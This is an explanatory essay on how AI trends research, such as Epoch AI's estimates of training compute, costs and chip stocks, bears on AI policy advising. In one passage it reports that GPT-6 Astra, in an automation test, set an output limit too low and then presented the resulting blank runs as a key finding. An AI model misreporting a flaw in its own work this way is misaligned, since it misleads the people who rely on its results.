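# How the analytical skills of AI trends researchers transfer to policy advising

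## What AI trends researchers and policy advisers do

AI trends researchers estimate how much computing power a company used to build a model, what that cost, how capable the model is and how fast each of these figures is growing. They work mostly from public data and also project future trends. Policy advisers, who work inside or outside government, give a decision-maker, such as a minister or the head of an agency, a set of options and a recommendation. Governments now write AI rules that depend on the kinds of figures trends researchers produce, which raises the question of how useful the researchers' skills are to an adviser. The answer varies by skill and depends on what people in each job spend their time doing.

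### Some vocabulary

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers measure the amount of computation in FLOP and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A training run is the long computation in which a company's chips adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well, and the total FLOP used in the run is its training compute. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task.

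Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in bulk from 2023, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and a hundred thousand would need less than twelve days. Because the figures are so large, researchers tend to think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²⁶ is two orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to compare models by their scores. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator expects to contain the true value nine times in ten. For example, an estimate of a model's training compute might read "10²⁶ FLOP, 90% interval 4×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁶". Someone who gives a hundred such ranges should expect about ten of them to miss, and if none do, the ranges were probably too wide.

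### Why anyone has to estimate

The companies that build the most advanced models know their own training compute to several digits, but almost nobody else does. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the nonprofit research organization Epoch AI, says in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the field exists because, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view.

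A compute threshold is the training compute figure above which a law or rule applies to a model or its developer, so whether a model is covered can depend on a number the developer has not disclosed. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at that level would not have covered those models. Before the company disclosed this, outsiders could only estimate it. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) relayed the post along with Anthropic's reason for raising the matter, which is that it wants rules to start at 10²⁵ FLOP.

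Epoch is the main organization doing this work. It started in 2022 by collecting data on AI models and now runs what Sevilla calls an open-source intelligence program, which tracks models, chips and supercomputers. It shares most of its results for free and does some paid work for clients, including Google, the Electric Power Research Institute, hardware and investment firms, and the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has repeatedly sought its help with policy decisions. For ARIA, a British research funding agency, Epoch studied compute trends, delivered a short private report on the agency's strategic questions and published the underlying data.

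Other organizations do parts of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks those models can complete. RAND, the American policy research organization, estimates quantities such as the electricity AI will need, often in studies that also recommend a policy. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of the same government department that hires Epoch.

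Outsiders who want to know more usually have to work with insiders, which can make their results less trusted or limit what they can publish. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known benchmark, and for a time was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI concedes that this reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models, and that it was a mistake to tell contributors about the funding only if they asked. It has since promised to disclose funders up front. It also hesitates to test models before their release, because a confidentiality agreement could stop it from publishing what it learns. An adviser inside government faces a harder version of this tradeoff, with better access but far less freedom to publish.

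### What the work produces

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (doubling in under five months). They also find signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. A good part of a trends researcher's job is warning readers not to mistake short-term variation for a change in trend.

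The same issue covers Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch has changed its statistical method and can now also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The old method did not allow such direct comparisons, which help readers distinguish a probable lead from a nearly certain one.

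In the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Stewart also mentions an estimate of how many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could soon exist. The upper bound is nearly two billion, but it assumes that the agents run on cheap models, so quoting it without that assumption would be very misleading.

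### The tasks behind the numbers

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) also gives a fairly concrete list of the organization's own work, though its purpose was to check whether AI could take that work over. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, chose three tasks that Epoch staff had done, most of them his own, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it. He judged the output by whether he would use it himself.

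The first task was to rebuild the interactive web page for Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than forty adjustable parameters. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a working site, but its predictions were wildly different from the real model's. The second task was to write an article on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, using survey data supplied to Claude Opus 4.5. The draft had no graphs, skipped some of the survey's questions and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims that Ho could not find support for. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, he still felt he would do better to start again. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its Substack newsletter, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude could barely copy and paste. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas transferred the main text but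 made up the footnotes.

Ho then forecast when AI would complete each task on the first try, using trends where he could find them. One was METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho expected this to reach about one working day by the end of 2026. The web page would take a person several days, so he gave AI a 10% chance of completing it by then and even odds by around the end of 2027.

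The forecast for the publishing task needed a correction because time horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, though they also double about twice a year. A headline horizon of five hours therefore becomes three to seven and a half minutes. Reaching a two-hour task from there takes four to just over five doublings, or about 2 to 2.7 years. Counting from February 2026, that gives a date between early and late 2028, and Ho put even odds at mid-2028. He had no trend to extend for the article and admitted to "vibes-based forecasting" in giving it a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and even odds by around the start of 2029.

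By October 2026 the exercise had grown. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, group into five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centers
- research design, meaning the planning of studies and experiments

Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch scored each output against a rubric of the points it would use to judge an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

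The points that models earned may have been the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output had a person submitted it, so the score doesn't show that models are two-thirds of the way to automation. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, though open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, struggled even with that. All the models did worse where the task called for judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still put so much into one graphic that it failed to communicate, while a staff designer with the same brief drew a simple chart.

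The most instructive failure was in research design, where models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Almost anyone who has worked with messy data learns to suspect the set-up first when a result looks striking, and that suspicion is much harder to write into a rubric than the ability to plot a line.

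The test had only eleven tasks, with one attempt at each, and the employer graded the results itself, so a difference of a few points between models means little. The test also understates how much of the job AI already does, because Epoch left out a basic chart-making task. It removed the task beforehand because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time, and staff partly automate that step in their daily work. The February and October results don't show a trend, since both the tasks and the rules changed.

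A November 2026 rerun with newer models had much the same outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. A model can therefore lead on combined benchmarks and still fall short at a trends researcher's work. For a researcher considering a move into policy, this probably means that the mechanical skills of writing scripts and making charts are losing their scarcity value faster than judgment about what to measure and whether to believe the results.

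### Where Epoch stops

Neither list of tasks includes telling anyone what to do, and Epoch AI leaves this out deliberately. Sevilla writes that Epoch AI wants to inform governments, but as an organization it takes no position on AI policy and makes no official recommendations. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society. Staff can share their own opinions, and Epoch AI can point out a policy's consequences.

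Sevilla's example of this last allowance is a compute threshold. Epoch might estimate how many developers a proposed threshold would affect, and add that keeping the number small will require raising the threshold. As training runs get bigger, a fixed threshold covers more companies each year. Epoch would be explaining how a government could keep the rule narrow, without taking a position on whether it should.

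The distinction between estimating a rule's effects and recommending a rule holds up reasonably well, but not completely, because someone has to choose which effects to count. A researcher could use the same database, with equal care, to estimate how many developers a rule would burden or how many powerful models would escape it, and the choice draws attention to either the burden or the gap. An adviser has to go beyond estimating what would happen under each threshold anyway, because the minister wants to know which one to pick.

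### How advice reaches a decision

The organizer of a recent competition in writing AI policy advice divides a central government's work into eight stages, from the first sign of an issue to the law or program that deals with it. The first two columns below follow that scheme. The third shows where trends research contributes, judging by the kinds of projects Epoch takes on.

| Stage | What happens | Where trends work comes in |
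|---|---|---|
| Identification | Someone notices an issue in the world | Usually here, with a new trend or a surprising estimate |
| Oxygen | Researchers, civil society or companies amplify it through reports, press releases and round tables | Usually here too, with public data and charts |
| Monitoring | Officials start paying attention and discuss whether to escalate | Sometimes, as a database that officials consult |
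| Escalation | Officials write to senior leaders about it | Seldom, beyond a figure that an official quotes |
| Steer | The leader tells them to ignore it, watch it or bring options | Not at all |
| Advice | Officials write specific options and a recommendation | Sometimes, through commissioned estimates |
| Decision | The leader chooses | Not at all |
| Implementation | Officials draft law, build a business case or open a consultation | Sometimes, with counts of whom a draft rule would cover |

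The scheme shows that the adviser's main product appears late in the process, although real governments skip and repeat stages, and a legislature works differently from a ministry. That product is often an options paper, a short document that sets out the decision to be made, the choices, their consequences and a recommendation. The reader may have fifteen minutes to read it and two days to act.

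The organizer thinks that most work on AI safety stays in the first two stages, and that ideas lose something each time they pass to someone new, because people misunderstand them or give them a different priority. The organizer proposes going straight to the sixth stage or even the eighth, with finished advice or draft legislation, and reports great success with this from personal experience. The approach seems plausible for a busy department with few staff, but it still relies on someone having done the earlier work, since a leader who has never heard of a problem is unlikely to want a bill about it.

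The organizer thinks the stages rest on two predictions, one of what the future is likely to be and one of how a given intervention would change it. Trends researchers mostly practice the first. Epoch does part of the second when it counts the developers above a proposed threshold, but that count assumes the companies won't change their plans in response. Once the threshold is law, some of them may train a model just below it. The official who recommends the threshold has to consider that beforehand, and whether the regulator could tell.

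## Estimating training compute from sparse public data

How reliably a regulator could tell that a model had crossed a threshold depends on how well outsiders can estimate its training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes three methods: multiplying the number of chips by the training time, counting the arithmetic operations that the model's design requires, and inferring compute from the model's benchmark scores.

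All three aim to estimate the FLOP used in the final training run and in training any earlier model the developer built on. Epoch leaves out experiments and abandoned versions, partly because developers seldom report them.

### Chips and time

The hardware method needs four inputs:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

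ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI released in 2020 to generate images, shows how little an estimator may have to work with. OpenAI's blog post said that one version trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip over 2,500 days. The chip's datasheet gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1×10²¹ FLOP

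OpenAI disclosed only the chip and the chip-days, so Epoch had to assume the number format. It assumed that a large company training a large model in 2020 would have used 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than 32-bit numbers but much faster to process. The V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 15.7 trillion with 32-bit numbers. If OpenAI had used 32-bit numbers, the estimate would drop to about an eighth, or 1×10²¹ FLOP.

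*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an earlier Epoch AI guide to the same methods, gives rules of thumb for such gaps. Work from before 2019 rarely used 16-bit numbers. Academics tend to leave the software on its default settings, and the guide quotes a typical answer from a couple of PhD students who were asked about this: "I press the train button and wait". If a paper doesn't name the chip, the estimator can guess from the company (Google usually uses its own chips, called TPUs) or take the average speed of the chips in that year's papers. Datasheets can also mislead, because some of the speeds they list apply only when the chip can skip over zeros, which isn't the case in training.

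Utilization is the method's weak point. The values Epoch AI collected for large language models ranged from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. In a later comparison of companies' research and training costs, Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% for the first stage of training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and training reinforces behavior that scores well. Chips run less efficiently in this later stage because the model spends much of its time generating answers. Direct evidence is scarce, and only 22 models had utilization estimates when Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute into its causes.

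### Counting the operations

The second method skips the chips and asks how much arithmetic the training must have involved. For a dense language model, one that uses all of its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on every piece of text, the formula is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters. D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data, counting a token again each time the model trains on it.

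The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which runs the token through the network, multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error, adds about 4 more. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass. Changing the parameters adds little computation because it happens only once for a large batch of tokens.

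Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI prefers this method whenever the details are available because it doesn't require a guess about utilization, but it can still give wrong estimates. Some authors count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, since chips can do both in one instruction, and copying such a figure without converting it halves the estimate. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in the same passage, which is trivial for short passages but grows with length.

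For a mixture-of-experts model, N should count only the active parameters, because the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. GPT-4 is rumored to have about 1.8 trillion parameters, with 280 billion active. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* combines the active figure with a reported 13 trillion tokens and gets about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4×10²⁶, more than six times as much.

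Hardware data provides another check on the GPT-4 estimate. The AI newsletter Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of one third, 95 days gives 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, in line with the count. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both estimates rely on leaks and may rely on the same one. Epoch AI compared the two methods more systematically on a few models with enough published detail and found that the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

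The weak point of counting is that it needs two numbers that companies have mostly stopped publishing.

### Working backward from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes almost nothing, its model's test scores still carry some information, since models with more training compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI used this to fill gaps in its list of large models:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known, and for the models in question.
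2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
3. Read the curve in reverse to find how much compute would normally produce the mystery model's score.
4. Repeat this for every available benchmark and take the median.

Epoch tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and then estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For Alibaba's Qwen-2, the estimate was 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP, and the true value was 3.0×10²⁴. For DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high, presumably because the model scored unusually well for its compute.

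DeepSeek's result shows the weakness of assuming that all developers turn compute into performance equally well. Developers also get better at this every year, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch limited its reference group to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the other models. It also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on this extra computation, and the curve would wrongly attribute its effect to training compute.

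Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores are fine for a rough list of large models, but they can't be used to study how compute relates to those scores. Each estimate comes from a curve that already assumes a relationship between the two, so the models will fit that curve very well when a researcher plots score against compute. Adding more of them makes the relationship look tighter without adding any evidence.

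Inferring a model's training compute from its benchmark score would cause an error that is harder to notice in a study of efficiency. If a company learns to reach a given score with a third of the compute, the method will still assign its model the old amount, and the researcher will conclude that efficiency hasn't improved. Epoch's database records how it made each estimate, so users can filter out those based on scores.

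### The 2017 Transformer by several routes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and included enough detail to estimate training compute by both direct methods. The team trained the larger version of their translation model, which had 213 million parameters, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips for 300,000 steps of about one second each, or 3.5 days.

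With the paper's value of 9.5 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the hardware method gives 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP at full speed, which is the figure the team published. At 30% utilization, it gives 6.9×10¹⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI counted operations layer by layer and got 3.1×10⁸ FLOP for one token's forward pass. It tripled this to include the backward pass and multiplied by 7.5 billion tokens (300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each), for a total of 7.0×10¹⁸ FLOP. The two methods seem to agree almost perfectly.

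The shortcut formula gives 6 × 213 million parameters × 7.5 billion tokens, or about 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP. This is nearly 40% more than the layer-by-layer count, though both are supposed to measure the same arithmetic.

The gap comes from a slip in Epoch's worked example. The network's attention layers, which combine information across tokens, split their work among 16 parallel "heads". The example gives each head an input of 64 numbers, but in the paper each head takes in all 1,024 numbers that represent a token and reduces them to 64, which requires much more computation. Correcting this raises the compute for an attention layer from 2.6 million to 8.5 million FLOP per token and the total to 9.3×10¹⁸ FLOP, within about 3% of the shortcut's estimate.

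| Route | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Hardware at full speed, as published | 2.3×10¹⁹ |
| Hardware at 30% utilization | 6.9×10¹⁸ |
| Epoch's layer count | 7.0×10¹⁸ |
| Layer count with the attention input corrected | 9.3×10¹⁸ |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 9.6×10¹⁸ |

Epoch's parameter count should have exposed the slip, but two errors happened to cancel. Using the same layer sizes, Epoch got a total of about 210 million parameters, close to the paper's 213 million. The attention input was too small, which left out about 53 million parameters. The example also counted three separate tables of word representations instead of the single shared one that Vaswani and colleagues used, which added about 61 million. Correcting both errors and using the paper's vocabulary of 37,000 tokens gives a total of 214 million.

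The agreement with the hardware estimate was also luck. If the true figure is around 9.5×10¹⁸, the chips ran at about 41% of the speed the paper assumed, rather than 30%. That is ordinary for a P100, since Epoch AI measured utilization between 30% and 75% on that chip for most kinds of model. The paper's smaller model, which has 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps in 12 hours, works out at only 30% on the same machine. So even a utilization figure taken from the same team and the same chips could have been wrong by a factor of 1.4.

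Each batch contained about 25,000 tokens of the source language and another 25,000 of the translation. Source tokens pass through one part of the network and translated tokens through the other, so a pair of tokens uses each parameter roughly once. Counting all 50,000 tokens separately would therefore make the compute estimate about twice as high as it should be.

None of these errors is large for a field where an estimate within a factor of two is good. But they show that two estimates can agree and both be wrong, so a third method is worth the extra ten minutes.

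### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August without publishing either model's size or amount of training data. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 did not follow this pattern.

The best evidence on GPT-4.5 concerns its hardware. Relying partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Epoch needed these figures to estimate costs, but they can also serve as inputs to the hardware formula. At 30% utilization, the formula gives between 9×10²⁵ and 4×10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of about 2×10²⁶.

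Benchmark scores suggest a much smaller run. Epoch AI's list of large models has GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of that middle value, and the figure apparently comes from the benchmark method. The hardware figure seems more believable, because researchers using the benchmark method can't distinguish a large model that disappoints from a small model that does well. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

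GPT-5's training cluster was not known, so the estimate rests on indirect evidence, such as price. At release, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5. Profit margins and chips may explain some of the difference, but the full sixtyfold gap would be hard to explain unless GPT-5 was a much smaller model.

OpenAI's incentives are another clue. Until about September 2024, companies typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as for all later training. New reinforcement learning techniques then made the later training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required running experiments and producing training data, which OpenAI probably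 lacked the time to do with Anthropic ahead in coding.

Chip supply also limited the size of the run. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the scale the old pattern implied, would have used about half of them for three months. This isn't quite independent support for Epoch's conclusion, since You works there and the author of the newsletter article had copy-edited Epoch's piece.

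The largest unknown was how much compute GPT-5's reinforcement learning used. According to one estimate that Epoch cites, reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024, it would reach 10% by January 2025 and 100% by May. Researchers therefore have to allow for a wide range, such as 10% to 200% of pretraining compute, which puts the total at 1.1 to 3 times the pretraining compute.

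Even at the top of that range, GPT-5 would have used more compute than GPT-4.5 only if its pretraining alone exceeded a third of GPT-4.5's total. If GPT-4.5 used 2×10²⁶ FLOP, a third is about 7×10²⁵, more than three times the compute of the original GPT-4, which seems unlikely for a model this cheap to run. If the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, a third is only 2×10²⁵, about the same as GPT-4, and the ranking becomes doubtful. The conclusion depends a good deal on trusting the estimate from satellite images over the one from benchmark scores.

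Epoch concluded that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5 in its final training run, though it called the exact numbers uncertain. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, once experiments are included. If a large model wrote some of the text that a smaller one trained on, it's also unclear whether the large model's own training should count toward the smaller one's final run.

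Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but OpenAI hasn't published a figure that would confirm or refute the prediction.

### An estimate that had to change

In December 2026, outsiders got a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included a chart of how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining, which was the source of the upper bound of 10²⁶ FLOP on most of that year's Claude models. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN passed on McCandlish's clarification that the bound includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

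Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed compute estimates on the forum, replied by revising one of them. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series started with a pretraining run of about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which comes to about 7×10²⁵ FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, roughly a quarter of the original estimate.

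Together, these two modest changes cut training compute to about a quarter. When the amount of data is a fixed multiple of the model's size, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so cutting the parameters by 30% roughly halves it. Halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins, assuming that the company's chips run at 60% to 70% utilization when serving customers. Nesov now thinks that figure is too high and suggests about 40%. Price is a useful clue to a model's size, as with GPT-5, but estimating a parameter count from it requires several more guesses.

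It's unclear which models the correction covers, because Anthropic said "most" and didn't name them. Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fall below the threshold and that the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, probably exceed it.

### What companies disclose now

Disclosure of training compute has been poor for years. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and another 86 that might have been, but too few details were available to confirm it. They urged developers to report their compute.

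The situation at the frontier has since become worse. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart of training compute because researchers can't produce even a rough estimate. No company has publicly reported a figure for any of the leading models on Ritchie's timeline, although companies already have to report the numbers to regulators. Almost none of the past year's leading models has an outside estimate. Existing estimates can be off by a factor of 30, the margin Epoch gives for its least confident grade.

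Frontier labs have started to publish information related to training compute. Besides a chart of text prediction, Anthropic now reports how it divides its computing power among different uses, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A training compute figure for each model would be more useful to an estimator.

Even that figure would need explanation, because Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, though an H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast. Nesov's first estimate for Opus assumed 8-bit training, and the revised one assumes 16-bit. The FLOP count fell to a quarter, but the number of H100s needed fell only by half, from about 50,000 to 25,000. A company that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training could report twice the compute from the same chips running for the same time.

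## Estimating costs, chip stocks and data centers

Companies that keep their training compute secret still have to buy chips, house them and pay for electricity. This leaves traces in price lists, company accounts and satellite images. Trends researchers use these traces to estimate what a model cost and how many chips a company has.

### What a training run costs

Chips outlast a training run, so a developer that buys $800 million of hardware hasn't spent $800 million on one model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* by amortizing the hardware, which means counting only the value it lost during the run. They assumed that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value a year, or about 28%, because the performance per dollar of new chips was improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year.

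OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how the method works, if the leaked figures of 25,000 A100 chips and about 95 days are right. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server raises that by a factor of 1.66, and the network between servers makes up 19% of the final total:

$15,000 × 1.66 ÷ 0.81 ≈ $30,700 per chip, or about $770 million for 25,000

Training began about two years after the A100 came out, and by then the hardware had lost nearly half its value:

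$770 million × 10^(−0.14 × 2) ≈ $404 million

A loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year is the same as a continuous rate of 0.322 a year, so over 95 days the run used up:

$404 million × 0.322 × 95/365 ≈ $34 million

Electricity adds little to the cost. At 400 watts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chips used $1.8 million worth, and the rest of the servers and the cooling might double that. The total is about $38 million, close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues published. Most of the inputs are theirs, so the match is better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that the estimate is accurate. They consider their estimates for models like this one accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

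Costs are harder to estimate for Google's models because Google trains them on its TPUs, which it didn't sell at the time. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a comparable Nvidia chip would have sold for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), about $5,200. Estimates for TPU-trained models are therefore accurate only to within a factor of five.

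A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly rental price for the chip. This gives costs about twice as high on average, partly because the largest developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. The two methods give nearly the same growth rate, so the simpler one is good enough for estimating a trend, though it is less reliable for the cost of a single model.

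Neither figure includes experiments, failed attempts or staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated from the few projects with public records that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Using the middle of that range, about 2.2, raises GPT-4's $40 million to roughly $90 million. For staff, they assumed that the 284 contributors OpenAI listed typically gave a fifth of their working time, at a full-time rate of $330,000 a year including company shares, which comes to about $19 million for each year of development. Across the four models they studied this way, staff made up 29% to 49% of the full cost, hardware 47% to 65% and energy 2% to 6%.

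GPT-4 therefore has at least five defensible costs:

| What the figure covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware value used up in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud rental prices, if the average gap applies | $80 million |
| Hardware value used up in all experiments and training | $90 million |
| The same, plus staff and electricity | $140 million to $190 million |
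| Buying the chips, servers and network | $800 million |

The fourth row follows from hardware's share of the full cost. An official who wants to know whether a new company could afford to compete needs the last row, because the company would have to raise that money before training anything. The fourth row is better for judging whether the model earned back its cost.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

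In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model and gave the training cost as $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the hardware.

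A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many news stories presented the figure as the whole cost of matching the American companies. Some set it against the billions those companies were spending on data centers. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

The fair comparison for V3's cost is with GPT-4's final training run at rental prices, about $80 million, which makes V3 about 14 times cheaper. Most of that gap comes from using less computation. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D formula gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated total. The remaining factor of roughly two comes from a lower cost per operation, because V3 trained on newer chips and partly with 8-bit numbers. This was a real achievement, although DeepSeek had 21 months of other people's progress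 to build on. Comparing V3's cost with the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware would give a meaningless gap of more than 140 times, because it sets the rental cost of one training run against the purchase price of hardware.

V3's cost also depends heavily on what is counted. Including experiments, using the same multiplier of 1.2 to 4, raises the compute cost to between $7 million and $22 million. Buying the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 would have cost $63 million even at the A100's price of $30,700 each, including servers and networking.

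The misreading mattered for policy because many observers concluded that American limits on chip exports to China had failed, or that chips no longer mattered much. Lennart Heim argued against both conclusions in *The Rise of DeepSeek*, a January 2025 commentary for RAND. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first export rules, of October 2022, and could sell it to China legally until the government tightened them a year later. DeepSeek's success was therefore little evidence of how well the tighter rules worked. Because chips stay in use for years, Heim expected export controls to take effect with a delay, as American companies built much larger data centers and Chinese ones had trouble keeping up. Chips still matter when training becomes more efficient, because the efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips.

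### Checking an estimate against a company's accounts

Until late 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaks for figures on private AI companies' spending. For Anthropic's 2025 costs, Epoch AI used reports in The Information, a technology news site, that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training and kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers. Epoch counted the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as inference spending. Training and inference together came to $6.8 billion of compute.

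Anthropic then filed to sell shares to the public, which made it possible to check the estimate from press reports. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than in the same months of 2025. That implies a rise from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion. If spending was already growing fourfold a year in 2025, it would have been about $2.8 billion in the last quarter of that year and $7.2 billion for the whole year. The estimate was within about 6% of that annual total.

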